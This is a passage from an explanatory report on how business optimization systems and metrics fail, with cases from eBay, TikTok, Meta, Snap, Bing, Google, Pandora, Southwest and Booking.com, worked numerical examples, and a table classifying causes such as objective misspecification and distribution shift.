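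Targeting by risk can also work. In the randomized experiment in *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, contacting likely leavers increased their lifetime value to the company by 2.1%, and by 6.4% when the company planned to call their friends as well. Likely leavers are good targets if they are also easy to persuade, but a company cannot learn that from a model of who leaves. It has to contact a random subset of them and compare that group with the rest, which takes many customers. With 10,000 people in each group and a 5% departure rate, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 percentage points, as large as many realistic effects.

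### eBay's search advertisements

People who search for a shop by name are very likely to buy from it, and they were probably going there anyway. In 2012, eBay used algorithms to manage advertisements on well over 100 million search terms, including its own name. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) measured the return on this spending in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*.

eBay first stopped advertising on searches that included its name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, while continuing on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through unpaid search results. eBay had been paying for visitors who would have come for free, and the experiment found no measurable short-term benefit from these advertisements.

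For other searches, such as the name of a product, eBay switched off its Google advertisements in about 30% of US regions for about two months. Comparing sales there with sales elsewhere suggested that the advertisements had raised sales by about 0.66%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. eBay's US marketplace had revenue of about $2.88 billion that year and spent about $51 million on search advertising, so the estimated return was

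$\frac{0.0066 \times 2{,}880}{51} - 1 \approx -63\%$

Each dollar of advertising brought in about 37 cents. The 95% confidence interval for the return on investment ran from −124% to −3%, so the advertisements probably lost money but may have nearly broken even.

Without an experiment, eBay would have greatly overestimated the return on its advertising. A simple statistical comparison of spending and sales put the return above 4,000%, and adjusting for region and date lowered it only to above 1,600%. Such methods overstate the return because people click on more advertisements when they already want to buy, so spending and sales rise together.

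The advertisements' effect also varied between customers, which the average did not show. New and infrequent users bought more because of the advertisements, but, like the shop in the example, eBay spent most of the money on frequent users, whose purchases did not change.

The advertisements on eBay's own name wasted money, with no sign that they reduced sales. Its other advertisements probably reduced short-term profit, while sales stayed the same or rose slightly. A less famous shop might get a better return, because fewer people would find it without help and a competitor could buy advertisements on its name. The estimate also leaves out new customers' later purchases.

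### Attributed and incremental users

More recent experiments suggest that attribution can still be far off. TikTok pays for advertising to attract new users and uses attribution to guide its daily budgets. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, compared the credited users with the results of 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets. They define the cannibalization rate as

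$C = 1 - \frac{\text{Lift}}{A}$

where $A$ is the number of new users credited to advertising and Lift is the number it actually added, as measured by experiment. In the eight results they publish, attribution exceeded the measured lift by between 179% and 334%. Of every 100 users credited to advertising, therefore, only about 23 to 36 were additional. The researchers call these results representative but withhold the overall figure as commercially sensitive.

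In one market, attribution overstated one channel's effect by 214% and another's by 334% in the same round, so TikTok could not correct both figures by dividing them by the same factor. If both channels had the same cost per credited user, each additional user would cost 38% more through the second channel. Software that optimized for credited users would rate the two channels equally.

TikTok now uses its experiments to train a model that corrects each day's attribution. On later experiments, the correction reduced the error by 91%. After TikTok began using the corrected figures to adjust its budgets, the cannibalization rate fell by about 15 percentage points. For example, if the rate fell from 70% to 55%, the number of additional users per 100 credited would rise from 30 to 45. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in TikTok's markets may have contributed.

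Advertising still added users in all the published results, so TikTok wasted money but did not reduce its growth. It could presumably have added more users by dividing its budget better.

Attribution can also give advertisements too little credit. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told advertisers that attribution based on fixed rules undervalued its advertisements by a median of 31%, according to PPC Land's *Meta's suite of truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact*. An advertiser would have to multiply the credited value by about 1.45 to correct for this. One likely reason is that people see an advertisement and buy later without clicking on it. Meta benefits from a higher estimate because it sells the advertisements, but its claim does not contradict TikTok's results. Rules differ in what they credit, and the same rule can miss some sales while crediting others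 that would have happened anyway.

Experiments with a control group avoid both errors because, as *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) explains, they compare total sales in each group, wherever a company records them. They cost too much for advertisers to test every campaign.

### Divergent delivery

Advertisers often test two ads against each other on a platform such as Facebook. The platform randomly assigns each user one of the two ads, but its software then decides which users actually see their assigned ad. Each time there is a chance to show a user an ad, an automated auction selects one based on advertisers' bids and each ad's estimated relevance, including how likely it is to produce the desired click or purchase. The two ads can therefore reach different kinds of people even during the test, which is called divergent delivery.

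Braun and Schwartz give the example of a landscaper who wants to know whether to promote beautiful gardens or gardens that save water. Suppose the audience consists of nature lovers and home decorators, and the beauty advertisement works better with both:

| | Water-saving advertisement | Beauty advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Nature lovers who respond | 8% | 10% |
| Home decorators who respond | 1% | 2% |
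| People the platform chooses | 800 nature lovers, 200 decorators | 200 nature lovers, 800 decorators |
| Responses in the test | 66 | 36 |
| Responses from 500 of each group | 45 | 60 |

The water-saving advertisement wins the test only because the platform showed it mostly to nature lovers, who respond more than other users to either advertisement. If the landscaper put the water-saving message on posters and leaflets, where no software chooses the audience, that message would get fewer responses than the beauty message. The landscaper cannot correct the result because the platform does not report which users belong to which group.

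Braun and Schwartz found such a difference in a 2018 test of job advertisements for the City of Detroit, which reached 96,150 people on Facebook and Instagram. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw advertisements for officers in a domestic violence unit, but 47.4% of those who saw the ones for patrol officers. The gap is small, but gender is one of the few characteristics that Facebook reports to advertisers, and the audiences may have differed more in ways the researchers could not see.

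Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) had much more data on audiences, because most of them work for Meta. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, they compared audiences on 86 measures, 72 of them from the numerical profile that Meta uses to target advertisements. They counted a difference as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In 181,890 tests of one advertisement against another, 22% of the differences were that large. In 3,204 "Lift" tests, which compare people who may see a campaign with a control group that cannot, only 0.16% were.

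Using the same audience, budget and bidding for both advertisements reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In such tests, 14.4% of differences were still meaningful when the advertiser asked the platform to find people likely to buy or take a similar action, compared with 5.1% when the advertiser only wanted people to notice the advertisement. Stricter settings, including a single still image and about one view per person, seemed to remove nearly all the imbalance, but only three of the 181,890 tests used them.

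Burtch and colleagues say divergent delivery is intentional. An advertiser who will keep using the platform wants to know how an advertisement performs with the audience the software finds for it. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, object to researchers treating such tests as if the platform had assigned the advertisements to people at random. These positions are compatible because the landscaper's test is a reasonable guide to future responses on Facebook but a poor one for deciding what to print on a leaflet.

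These tests can mislead even an advertiser who stays on the platform, because they count only purchases credited to an advertisement. The winner may be the one that the software showed to people who were about to buy anyway. Burtch and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not establish which advertisement has the larger incremental effect. With a control group for each advertisement, the advertiser could measure each one's effect on its own audience, but the two audiences would still differ.

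The Detroit test and the Meta study show how an advertiser could choose the wrong message. Neither measured lost sales, so they don't show that automated delivery has left advertisers worse off. They also didn't compare automated campaigns with ones that people targeted by hand, which would be a more direct test of the software.

### Bidding on incremental results

Meta's standard setting credits an advertisement when someone sees it and buys within a chosen period of one to seven days, according to Social Media Today. Advertisers can now choose a setting that optimizes for incremental results, using AI to estimate which purchases happened because of the advertisement. In principle, this corrects the objective, because the software is no longer rewarded for finding people who would have bought anyway.

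Advertisers in an early trial saw an average improvement of about 20%, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance*. AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* reports a later figure of 46% more incremental conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants. Both figures come from Meta. Nobody can observe an ad's effect on any one person, so the software's estimates of that effect may be much less certain than its predictions of who will buy.

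Even a large improvement would not guarantee a profit. If eBay's 2012 advertisements had produced 46% more extra sales for the same money, each dollar spent would have brought in about 54 cents instead of 37.

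## Why did changes that looked good in the short run reduce revenue or use?

Companies that sell advertising space can misjudge its effects as easily as the companies that buy it. In spring 2025 Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, changed its advertising auction to get better results for advertisers. Some campaigns then won advertising space at much lower prices, and growth in Snap's advertising revenue fell from about 9% in the first quarter to about 1% in April. Snap reversed the change. The effect on Snap's revenue appeared within weeks, but other changes raise revenue at first and reduce it over many months, as people click on fewer advertisements or use the product less.

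### Lower prices at Snap

In a common type of auction for an app's advertising space, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a shoe shop makes one sale per thousand views and usually pays $8 per thousand. New bidding software then finds it auctions with weaker competition, where the price is $5. The shop's advertising cost per sale falls from $8 to $5, but the effect on the app's revenue depends on how the shop uses the savings:

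| | Views bought | Shoe sales | App's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old price | 100,000 | 100 | $800 |
| New price, same number of views | 100,000 | 100 | $500 |
| New price, same budget | 160,000 | 160 | $800 |

The shop is better off in both of the last two rows. The app loses $300 in one. In the other, it earns the same amount but uses 60,000 extra views that it might have sold to someone else.

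Snap has not explained how its change lowered prices. Its *Q2 2025 Investor Letter* (2025) says only that the company was trying to improve advertisers' results and that some campaigns cleared the auction "at substantially reduced prices". When an analyst asked whether this was a bug or a deliberate price cut that went too far, Derek Andersen, the finance chief, did not say which (*Q2 2025 Quarterly Earnings Call Q&A Transcript*, 2025). He said many internal and external changes had overlapped, which made the cause hard to identify until the rollout had widened.

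| Period in 2025 | Growth in advertising revenue | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | about 9% | – |
| April | about 1% | auction change, Ramadan timing, import rules |
| May | largely recovered | Snap had reversed the auction change |
| Mid-June to July | 3–4% | wider rollout of a new advertising format |

Ramadan brings extra advertising. It lasted into April in 2024 but ended in March in 2025, so April 2025 looked weak by comparison. The new import rules restricted "de minimis", a US duty exemption for cheap parcels, which many online retailers had relied on. These rules still applied in May, so they cannot explain the recovery. The timing of Ramadan might explain part of it, because the unfavourable comparison ended at about the time Snap reversed the auction change.

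Growth slowed by about 10 percentage points in direct-response advertising, which aims for an immediate purchase or app installation, while brand advertising improved slightly. Andersen said the auction problem had mainly affected direct response. But online retailers hit by the import rules probably buy mostly direct-response advertisements, so the rules could also explain the difference.

The drop from 9% to 1% cost Snap roughly $30 million in April, if that month normally brings in a third of the quarter's advertising revenue. The auction change probably caused a large part of this loss, but Snap never published a separate figure. If Snap judged the change mainly by advertisers' results, the cause was objective misspecification, because that measure left out Snap's own revenue.

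Cheaper advertisements might eventually have attracted enough new spending to make up for the loss. Snap deliberately took that risk in June, when it expanded Sponsored Snaps, advertisements that appear among a user's chats. The extra advertising space lowered prices across the platform and growth slowed to 3–4%, but Snap kept the format because it expected demand to catch up. Over the quarter, it showed 15% more advertisements at an average price 10% lower, which together account for its revenue growth of about 4%.

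### A search engine that earned more by getting worse

Snap's revenue fell when something went wrong, but a fault in an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, raised revenue by giving users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because these had become more useful compared with the ordinary results.

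Two of Bing's main long-term goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the fault seemed to serve both. To explain the contradiction, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. More sessions per user are a good sign, because satisfied people come back. More queries per session are usually a bad sign, because people are taking longer to find an answer. Suppose the average user normally has 10 sessions a month:

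| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Poor results, at first | 10 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Poor results, later | 8.5 | 2.2 | 18.7 |

In this example, a 9% fall in sessions per user cancels out the gain in queries. But if each session brings in 30% more revenue, sessions have to fall by 23% before the company earns less than it did with good results.

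Nobody measured the long-term harm at Bing, because the faulty version didn't run long enough to show how many people would leave. Kohavi and colleagues argue for it by comparing the fault to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers to competitors. The comparison is plausible, since people can switch search engines easily.

Microsoft made sessions per user a key part of how it judges experiments on Bing. Queries per session are harder to use, because a fall can mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. The number of users cannot be used as a measure, because the experiment's design fixes how many people are in each group.

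A sudden jump in revenue can be a real improvement. Kohavi's book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* describes a new layout for the titles of Bing's advertisements that set off an alarm for suspiciously high revenue. Revenue had really risen by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the US alone, with no significant damage to the main measures of users' experience. Microsoft repeated the experiment several times over a long period.

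### Learning to ignore advertisements

Google measured the kind of delayed reaction that Kohavi and colleagues could only infer. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a study of "ads blindness", in which people become less inclined to click on search advertisements, and its opposite, "sightedness".

Running a test for longer does not isolate this learning. If one group sees more ads than another for three months, the difference in their clicks combines the immediate effect of the extra ads with the gradual change in people's habits. The immediate effect can also vary with the season and other system updates by more than the size of the learning effect.

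The researchers therefore added a second stage. After the test, which typically lasted about three months, both groups went back to seeing the same advertisements as each other. Any remaining difference in their clicks had to come from what they had experienced during the test.

This method measures learning only at the end of the test, so Google also used a design that tracks it daily. Each day, Google showed the heavier ad load to a new random sample of users who normally saw the standard load. These users saw the same load as the long-running test group but had not had time to get used to it. The difference in behavior between the two groups measures how much the long-running group has learned so far.

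For ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level roughly along an exponential curve:

$L(t) = L_\infty \left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$

Here $L(t)$ is the change in clicking after $t$ days, $L_\infty$ is the eventual change and $\tau$ sets the speed. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 10% at once, people eventually become 12% less likely to click, and $\tau$ is 60 days:

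| Days since the change | Fall in clicking | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +10% |
| 14 | 2.5% | +7.3% |
| 90 | 9.3% | −0.3% |
| Eventually | 12% | −3.2% |

A two-week test would recommend a change that eventually loses money. Even after three months, the result would look like a draw.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute blindness (people becoming less likely to click on advertisements) and sightedness (people becoming more likely to) to the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on before. Quality here means how relevant the advertisements were and how good the pages they linked to were. In 2011 Google changed its auction to account for each advertisement's long-term effect. It also found strong learning effects on smartphones, and cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search results by about half over two years.

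The researchers say the mobile cut was good for both users and the business. If so, Google had been earning less than it would have with a lighter ad load. This is the clearest sign in any of these cases that a company had shown more advertising than was most profitable, though it comes from Google's own staff and without revenue figures. The results may also be biased because Google tracked people through cookies, small files stored in their browsers, and people who never delete them may behave unusually. Hohnhold and colleagues answer that such a bias would not explain why the quality of the advertisements reliably predicted the learning.

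### Twenty-one months at Pandora

The American music service Pandora ran a much longer experiment, from June 2014 to April 2016, in which it varied how many advertisements interrupted the music for users of its mobile app. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for almost 35 million listeners.

Pandora normally scheduled four breaks an hour, alternating between one and two advertisements. In the experiment, it tried three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements in each. Each of the nine combinations had about 1.8 million listeners, and a control group of 18 million kept the normal schedule. People heard fewer advertisements than planned, partly because Pandora did not always have a suitable one to play.

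| Schedule | Advertisements heard per hour | Listening in the final month | Approximate total advertisements heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 breaks of 1 | 2.7 | +1.8% | −23% |
| Control | 3.6 | – | – |
| 4 breaks of 2 | 4.3 | −1.8% | +15% |
| 6 breaks of 2 | 5.0 | −2.9% | +34% |

Each additional advertisement per hour, a 27.6% increase over what the control group heard, reduced listening by 2.08%, with a margin of error of 0.23 percentage points. The effect was about a third of its final size in the first month or two and kept growing until it leveled off after 12 to 15 months.

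Of the decline in Pandora listening, 42% came from people listening on fewer days and 40% from people who did not listen at all in the final month. Only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days people used Pandora. This supports Bing's focus on how often people return, but it also means that a short experiment may miss much of the change.

More advertising clearly reduced use of Pandora, but it probably did not reduce advertising revenue. People on the heaviest schedule still heard about a third more advertisements in total, as the table's last column shows. Pandora would have earned less from them only if the average price of an advertisement had fallen by more than a quarter. That could have happened if Pandora struggled to find buyers for the extra slots, but the company did not allow the researchers to discuss its advertising revenue.

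Some listeners paid to avoid the advertisements. For every 1,000 people, one more advertisement per hour led to about 1.4 additional subscribers at $4.99 a month, and about 3.4 fewer people who listened at all in the final month. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which subscriptions settled in under six months but listening took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore count nearly all the new subscriptions but only part of the lost listening, and would make extra advertising look better than it is.

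Pandora could not have learned this from its ordinary records. When Goli and colleagues analysed only the control group, they estimated that one more advertisement per hour reduced listening by 3.5%, 6.3% or 11.5%, depending on which of three standard statistical methods they used. One reason such records are misleading is that Pandora's contracts limit how often a person hears the same advertisement, so the heaviest listeners run out of advertisements. Hearing fewer advertisements then appears to cause people to listen more. This error could lead a company to show too few advertisements, which would also cost it money.

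Newer evidence suggests that Facebook users also react weakly to the number of advertisements. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,810 users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82% of the advertisements increased time spent on Facebook by only 6%, or about 0.07% for each 1% of advertisements removed, which is almost the same as Pandora's long-run figure. Replacing targeted advertisements with untargeted ones sharply reduced clicks and long-run use, which fits Google's finding that quality matters.

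Particularly annoying advertisements can do more damage. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, with a total of 10 million people, and found that traffic, searches and clicks were as much as 6% lower among people who had seen intrusive advertisements. The decline continued over 60 days.

### Notifications and habits

Each notification may bring someone back to an app today but make the next one easier to ignore. Meta has reported that when Facebook tested sending fewer notifications, people used it less at first and more later. A team that judged the test by its early results would have gone back to sending more.

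Meta (2022) describes an experiment in which Instagram randomly sent or dropped each notification to estimate how much activity each one adds. Instagram's software ranks notifications by this added activity and sends the highest-ranked ones within a fixed limit. This avoids crediting notifications for visits that would have happened anyway, the same error that occurs in sales attribution. But dropping a single notification reveals little about how people would behave after a year of receiving fewer, so the method could still miss the slow improvement that Facebook saw.

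Some short-run gains fade without doing any harm. In an experiment, Spotify gave one group of users personalized podcast recommendations, which had large effects during the test. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that these effects soon shrank after the experiment ended, and in some cases vanished, leaving the group almost identical to the comparison group. The comparison resembles Google's second stage, but here users' habits showed no lasting change.

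### Choosing a short-term measure

Most companies can't wait 21 months to decide on each change, so they rely on a surrogate metric, a short-term proxy for a long-term outcome. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, recommends judging experiments by short-term measures that predict long-term value well.

A measure can predict long-term results well in ordinary data and still fail to predict the long-term effect of a change. People who search a lot this month are probably more likely to return next month, so the number of queries may predict loyalty among Bing's users. But the fault raised queries for a different reason, and it presumably made people less loyal.

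Let $T$ record whether a user got the change, $S$ the surrogate, $Y$ the long-term outcome and $X$ what the company knew about the user beforehand. The surrogate captures the whole effect of the change if

$Y \perp T \mid S, X$

This means that among users with the same background and the same value of the surrogate, the long-term outcome does not depend on whether they got the change. The change must therefore affect the outcome only through the surrogate. To use old data for the prediction, the company must also assume that the relation between surrogate and outcome has stayed the same. In a simple case, the long-term effect is

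$\Delta Y = \beta \, \Delta S + \delta$

where $\beta$ is the usual change in the outcome for each unit of the surrogate, and $\delta$ is the effect by any other route. The prediction is right if $\beta$ has not changed and $\delta$ is zero.

Suppose a video site's new recommendations raise viewing time by 5%. In the past, each 1% increase in viewing time has come with a 0.2% increase in the number of people still using the site a year later, so the company predicts 1% more users. But if the software increased viewing partly through misleading titles, which drive away 3% of users, the site ends up with 2% fewer users.

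The best way to check whether early results predict later ones is to compare them across many past experiments. This is slow because each long experiment gives only one data point. Google had so few that Hohnhold and colleagues worried about overfitting, in which a model matches past results by chance and fails on new ones. They chose simple models based on ad quality. These models predicted how people would react to many changes in the advertising system, but the effects of changes to the page's appearance were much harder to predict.

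For recommendation software, a natural long-term outcome is whether people come back. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) explain that software has trouble learning from such outcomes directly because the company rarely observes them and any single recommendation has little influence on them. They look for earlier signals to use instead. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* reports substantial gains at a podcast service from optimizing for results over weeks or months.

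The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) questions whether clicks and viewing time are the right signals to start from, and proposes that recommendation systems serve what people want on reflection. Platforms could ask users about their preferences, survey some users and predict everyone else's answers, or give more weight to actions that take deliberate effort. These signals would probably detect the misleading titles in the example, because people can watch a video and still say it wasted their time. A platform would still need long experiments to find out whether better answers lead to more use or revenue.

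Large platforms also have to reconcile measures that conflict. *Applications of Causal Machine Learning in Building a Unified Metric System* (Zheng, 2025) describes work at the gaming platform Roblox, where some changes affect players' activity and spending, and others affect game creators, infrastructure or safety. Roblox wants a common measure so that its teams work towards the same goal. Snap faced this kind of conflict when its auction change lowered advertisers' costs but reduced its own revenue.

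To use a common measure, a company would have to state how much of one result it will give up for another. The measure would also be subject to Goodhart's law, because every team would be trying to raise it.

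## Which causes explain the cases, and how common are such failures?

An objective that leaves something out, as Snap's probably did, is the most common main cause in the table below. A dagger (†) marks cases with evidence of waste or a failure to help, but no proof that the system made the target metric worse.

| Case | Target metric | What happened to it | Main cause | Contributing causes | Strength of evidence |
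|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company's plan recommendations | Customers kept | 10.0% of those called left, against 6.4% of the control group | Misspecification: ignored the effect of a call | None identified | Strong: randomized experiment |
| eBay's search advertisements | Short-term profit | About 37 cents back per dollar spent | Misspecification: counted sales that would have happened anyway | None identified | Good: regional experiment, wide margin of error |
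| Zillow Offers | Profit | $881 million loss before tax in 2021 | Distribution shift: price growth slowed | Push to buy more homes; adverse selection | Strong for the loss, weak for the cause |
| Louisville's school buses | Punctuality | 68% of recorded first-morning arrivals came after the bell | Misspecification: probably unrealistic stop times, little spare time | Added stops; driver shortage; late review | Good for the lateness, moderate for the comparison with the old routes |
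| Google's mobile search advertisements | Long-run revenue | Lower than with about half as many advertisements, by Google's account | Misspecification: ignored later clicks | Feedback through users' habits | Moderate: long experiments, no revenue figures |
| Snap's advertising auction | Advertising revenue | Growth fell from about 9% to 1% | Misspecification: probably ignored Snap's own revenue | Ramadan timing; import rules | Moderate: recovery after reversal |
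| Nike's shoe planning | Sales and profit | Shortages of some shoes, excess of others | Input fault: duplicate and missing orders | Customized software; weak demand | Moderate: company filings and press |
| Southwest's recovery software † | Flights completed | About 16,700 cancellations | Distribution shift: too many late cancellations | Outdated crew records; aircraft program that ignored crews; feedback | Disputed |
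| Gap's staff scheduling † | Sales | 3.3% higher with steadier shifts | Misspecification: ignored the cost of unstable hours | Late changes by head office | Strong for steadier shifts, weak against the software |
| Airline seat control † | Revenue | Falls in models and simulations | Feedback loop | Misspecification: treated demand as fixed | Strong in theory, indirect for real airlines |
| TikTok's advertising budgets † | New users | Rose, but by far less than credited | Misspecification: counted users who would have joined anyway | None identified | Strong: repeated experiments |
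| Citi Bike's rewards † | Bicycle availability | No measured citywide fall | Misspecification: no charge for causing an imbalance | Riders exploiting the rule | Weak: press reports |
| Instacart's stock predictions † | Ordered items found | Fell by nearly 30% in the rush | Distribution shift: stockpiling | Slow store data | Moderate: company's account |
| Unity's advertising tool † | Advertising revenue | About $110 million less than with a working tool | Input fault: bad training data | Platform fault | Moderate: company's estimate |

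eBay's case counts only if the company wanted short-term profit, because its sales did not fall. The table omits the AI-run shops, since no optimizer in the strict sense ran them. It also omits Pandora's heavier advertising, which reduced listening but probably raised revenue.

Objective misspecification is the main cause in eight of the 14 cases, and in five of the seven without a dagger. That count depends on how broadly one defines misspecification, because almost any failure could be described as a missing assumption. Zillow's forecasts, for example, did not allow for a sudden slowdown in price growth. The table therefore lists misspecification as the main cause only where the system would probably have chosen badly even with accurate data and in the conditions its builders expected.

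### Telling the causes apart

To test for misspecification, an investigator can take the data the system had at the time, correct the assumptions and score the system's plan by the target metric. In the bakery example, the software's route delivers two of three orders on time and the driver's old route delivers all three, so the software's plan was worse from the start, with accurate data and normal traffic. In Louisville, an investigator could time buses at real stops, put those times into the timetable and calculate how late each bus would run.

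If distribution shift caused a failure, the system's errors should have jumped after conditions changed. Zillow could check this by comparing its forecasts with resale prices before and after the 2021 slowdown. Making the same comparison for a simple forecast, such as last month's average price, would help show whether the period was hard for anyone to predict.

This check can miss a feedback loop. In the 100-seat flight example, the forecast error shrank as revenue fell. The remedy is to fix the system's decisions on some randomly chosen flights, so that it can't influence the data from them. If the airline always protects 60 seats on those flights, it keeps making 36 high-fare sales on each. On the other flights, high-fare sales fall from 36 to 21.6 and then 13. Travellers are the same on both sets of flights, so the system's decisions must be causing the decline.

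To test for an input fault, the investigator corrects the data and reruns the program unchanged. With the right orders, the planner in the Nike example would make equal numbers of the two shoes. Running this test early makes sense because bad data can distort the others.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a way to recognize the causal case of Goodhart's law, in which raising a proxy does nothing for the goal. The problem disappears if one only selects situations where the proxy is already high, rather than raising it. For example, eBay's sales were high when it advertised heavily, though the advertisements added little.

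### A disputed case

Southwest's collapse at Christmas 2022 is a useful case for these tests, because the airline and its pilots' union disagree about the cause.

The evidence for distribution shift is mixed. Southwest cancelled only about 70 of 26,000 flights over Thanksgiving, a month before the collapse, according to The Wall Street Journal, but a calm week hardly tests recovery software. The airline also said that SkySolver, its crew program, had helped it through recent hurricanes and snowstorms. Those storms would be a better comparison if Southwest published the figures. But the airline had a smaller collapse in October 2021, so its recovery could fail without extreme weather.

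The union's president complained that SkySolver had sent one pilot as a passenger from Baltimore to Manchester, New Hampshire, and back the next day, without a flight to operate. Either a bad objective or outdated records could have produced this trip. If the program's data listed a Manchester flight that needed a pilot, sending one was sensible, even if Southwest had since cancelled that flight. Rerunning SkySolver with the correct flights and crew locations would distinguish between the two explanations. The equivalent test for Baker, the aircraft program, is to require a crew for every flight it keeps and count how many more flights could have operated.

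Jordan, Southwest's chief executive, said that an airline normally recovers in three or four days if it keeps operating, but Southwest recovered only after it cut about two-thirds of its flights. That fits a feedback loop, but the smaller schedule also needed fewer crews, so the cut was an imperfect test for feedback.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Suppose a storm disrupts 75 crew assignments an hour. An aircraft program that ignores crews disrupts another 25, and schedulers with outdated records repair 80. Fixing any one of the three problems prevents a backlog:

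| Situation | Disrupted per hour | Repaired per hour | Backlog after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three problems | 100 | 80 | 480 |
| Aircraft program allows for crews | 75 | 80 | 0 |
| Accurate crew records | 100 | 105 | 0 |
| Storm a third milder | 75 | 80 | 0 |

The union could correctly say that better software would have prevented this collapse, and the airline could correctly say the same of a milder storm. Dividing the blame into percentages would be pointless, because the full backlog would not have occurred without both problems.

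In a worse storm that disrupts 105 assignments an hour, no single fix is enough, but any two together are. An investigator who removed one cause at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

### How many tested changes do harm?

A collection of failures cannot show how common failure is. The closest thing to a failure rate comes from companies that test changes on a random group of users before adopting them. Most of these changes are new features or page layouts, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often optimizers fail.

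At Microsoft, about a third of tested ideas had a significant positive effect, a third had a significant negative effect and a third had neither, according to Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016). Success is rarer in products that companies have refined for years. GrowthBook, which sells testing software, lists success rates of 15% at Bing and 10% at Booking.com, Netflix and Google's advertising business. Kohavi puts the rate at Airbnb at 8%, in an interview excerpted in Lenny Distilled's *Most experiments fail*. These success rates don't show how often changes did harm, because the failures include changes that had no effect.

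Newer figures are similar. Optimizely, another software vendor, found that about 12% of experiments improved their main metric. Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, from 2025, gives the same share for the two divisions that run about 80% of the company's experiments. About 64% gave a clear enough result to guide a decision, and the rest had technical faults, had too little data or ended early.

Spotify now abandons 42% of the changes it tests, according to *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026). The share of changes that do harm is probably lower. Rydberg attributes the decisions to measured declines, but the 42% also includes changes that failed to improve their target or helped too little to justify the added complexity. Spotify also tests many technical updates that nobody expects to improve the product, which lowers its success rate.

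*Squoosh Bench* (2026) reports a much higher success rate. In 318 past website tests, the changed version did better in 43% and the original in 36%, while 21% were inconclusive. But the paper selected these tests to evaluate a system called UX-1, so they may not be typical of what companies try.

Some apparent successes are also luck. Suppose a share $\pi$ of changes really help, a test detects 80% of those, and a useless change passes by chance 2.5% of the time. The share of apparent successes that are false is then

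$\frac{0.025(1-\pi)}{0.025(1-\pi) + 0.8\pi}$

If a third of changes help, about 6% of the apparent successes are false, rising to 22% if only 10% help. These results match GrowthBook's figures for Microsoft and Booking.com. Some apparent harm is also due to chance.

Most of the harm in these figures never reached all users because the companies found it in time. Rydberg (2026), in *The Real ROI of Experimentation*, argues that companies without such tests launch a similar proportion of harmful changes but cannot identify them. Spotify has an interest in this conclusion because it sells its testing platform, but the argument is plausible, since each loss may be too small to notice. Twenty changes that each reduce use by 0.2% would together reduce it by about 4%.

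AI coding tools may increase the number of harmful changes by making features easier to build. Rydberg calculates that if a team went from building 10 features a quarter to 40, the number making the product worse would rise from 5 to 20. This assumes that every feature that fails to help does harm. At Microsoft's rate of harmful changes, the number would rise from about 3 to 13.

### Better predictions without better results

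Evidence from Booking.com concerns systems that are closer to optimizers. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) covers about 150 models that the travel company used for tasks such as recommending hotels and choosing which reviews to show. The company measured the models' value in randomized experiments, using results such as bookings, cancellations and customer service calls.

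When Booking.com replaced a successful model with one that predicted better on past data, business results did not reliably improve. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between the gain in prediction and the gain in business results across 23 models. With so few models, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a modest one.

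Bernardi and colleagues offer several explanations:

- There may be little value left to gain once a model works well.
- The old and new models may agree about most customers. If they disagree about 5% of them and the new one raises bookings by 2% within that group, total bookings rise by only 0.1%.
- Very accurate predictions can unsettle customers.
- The model may improve a proxy at the expense of the target. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. People clicked, presumably to compare them, but became less likely to book.

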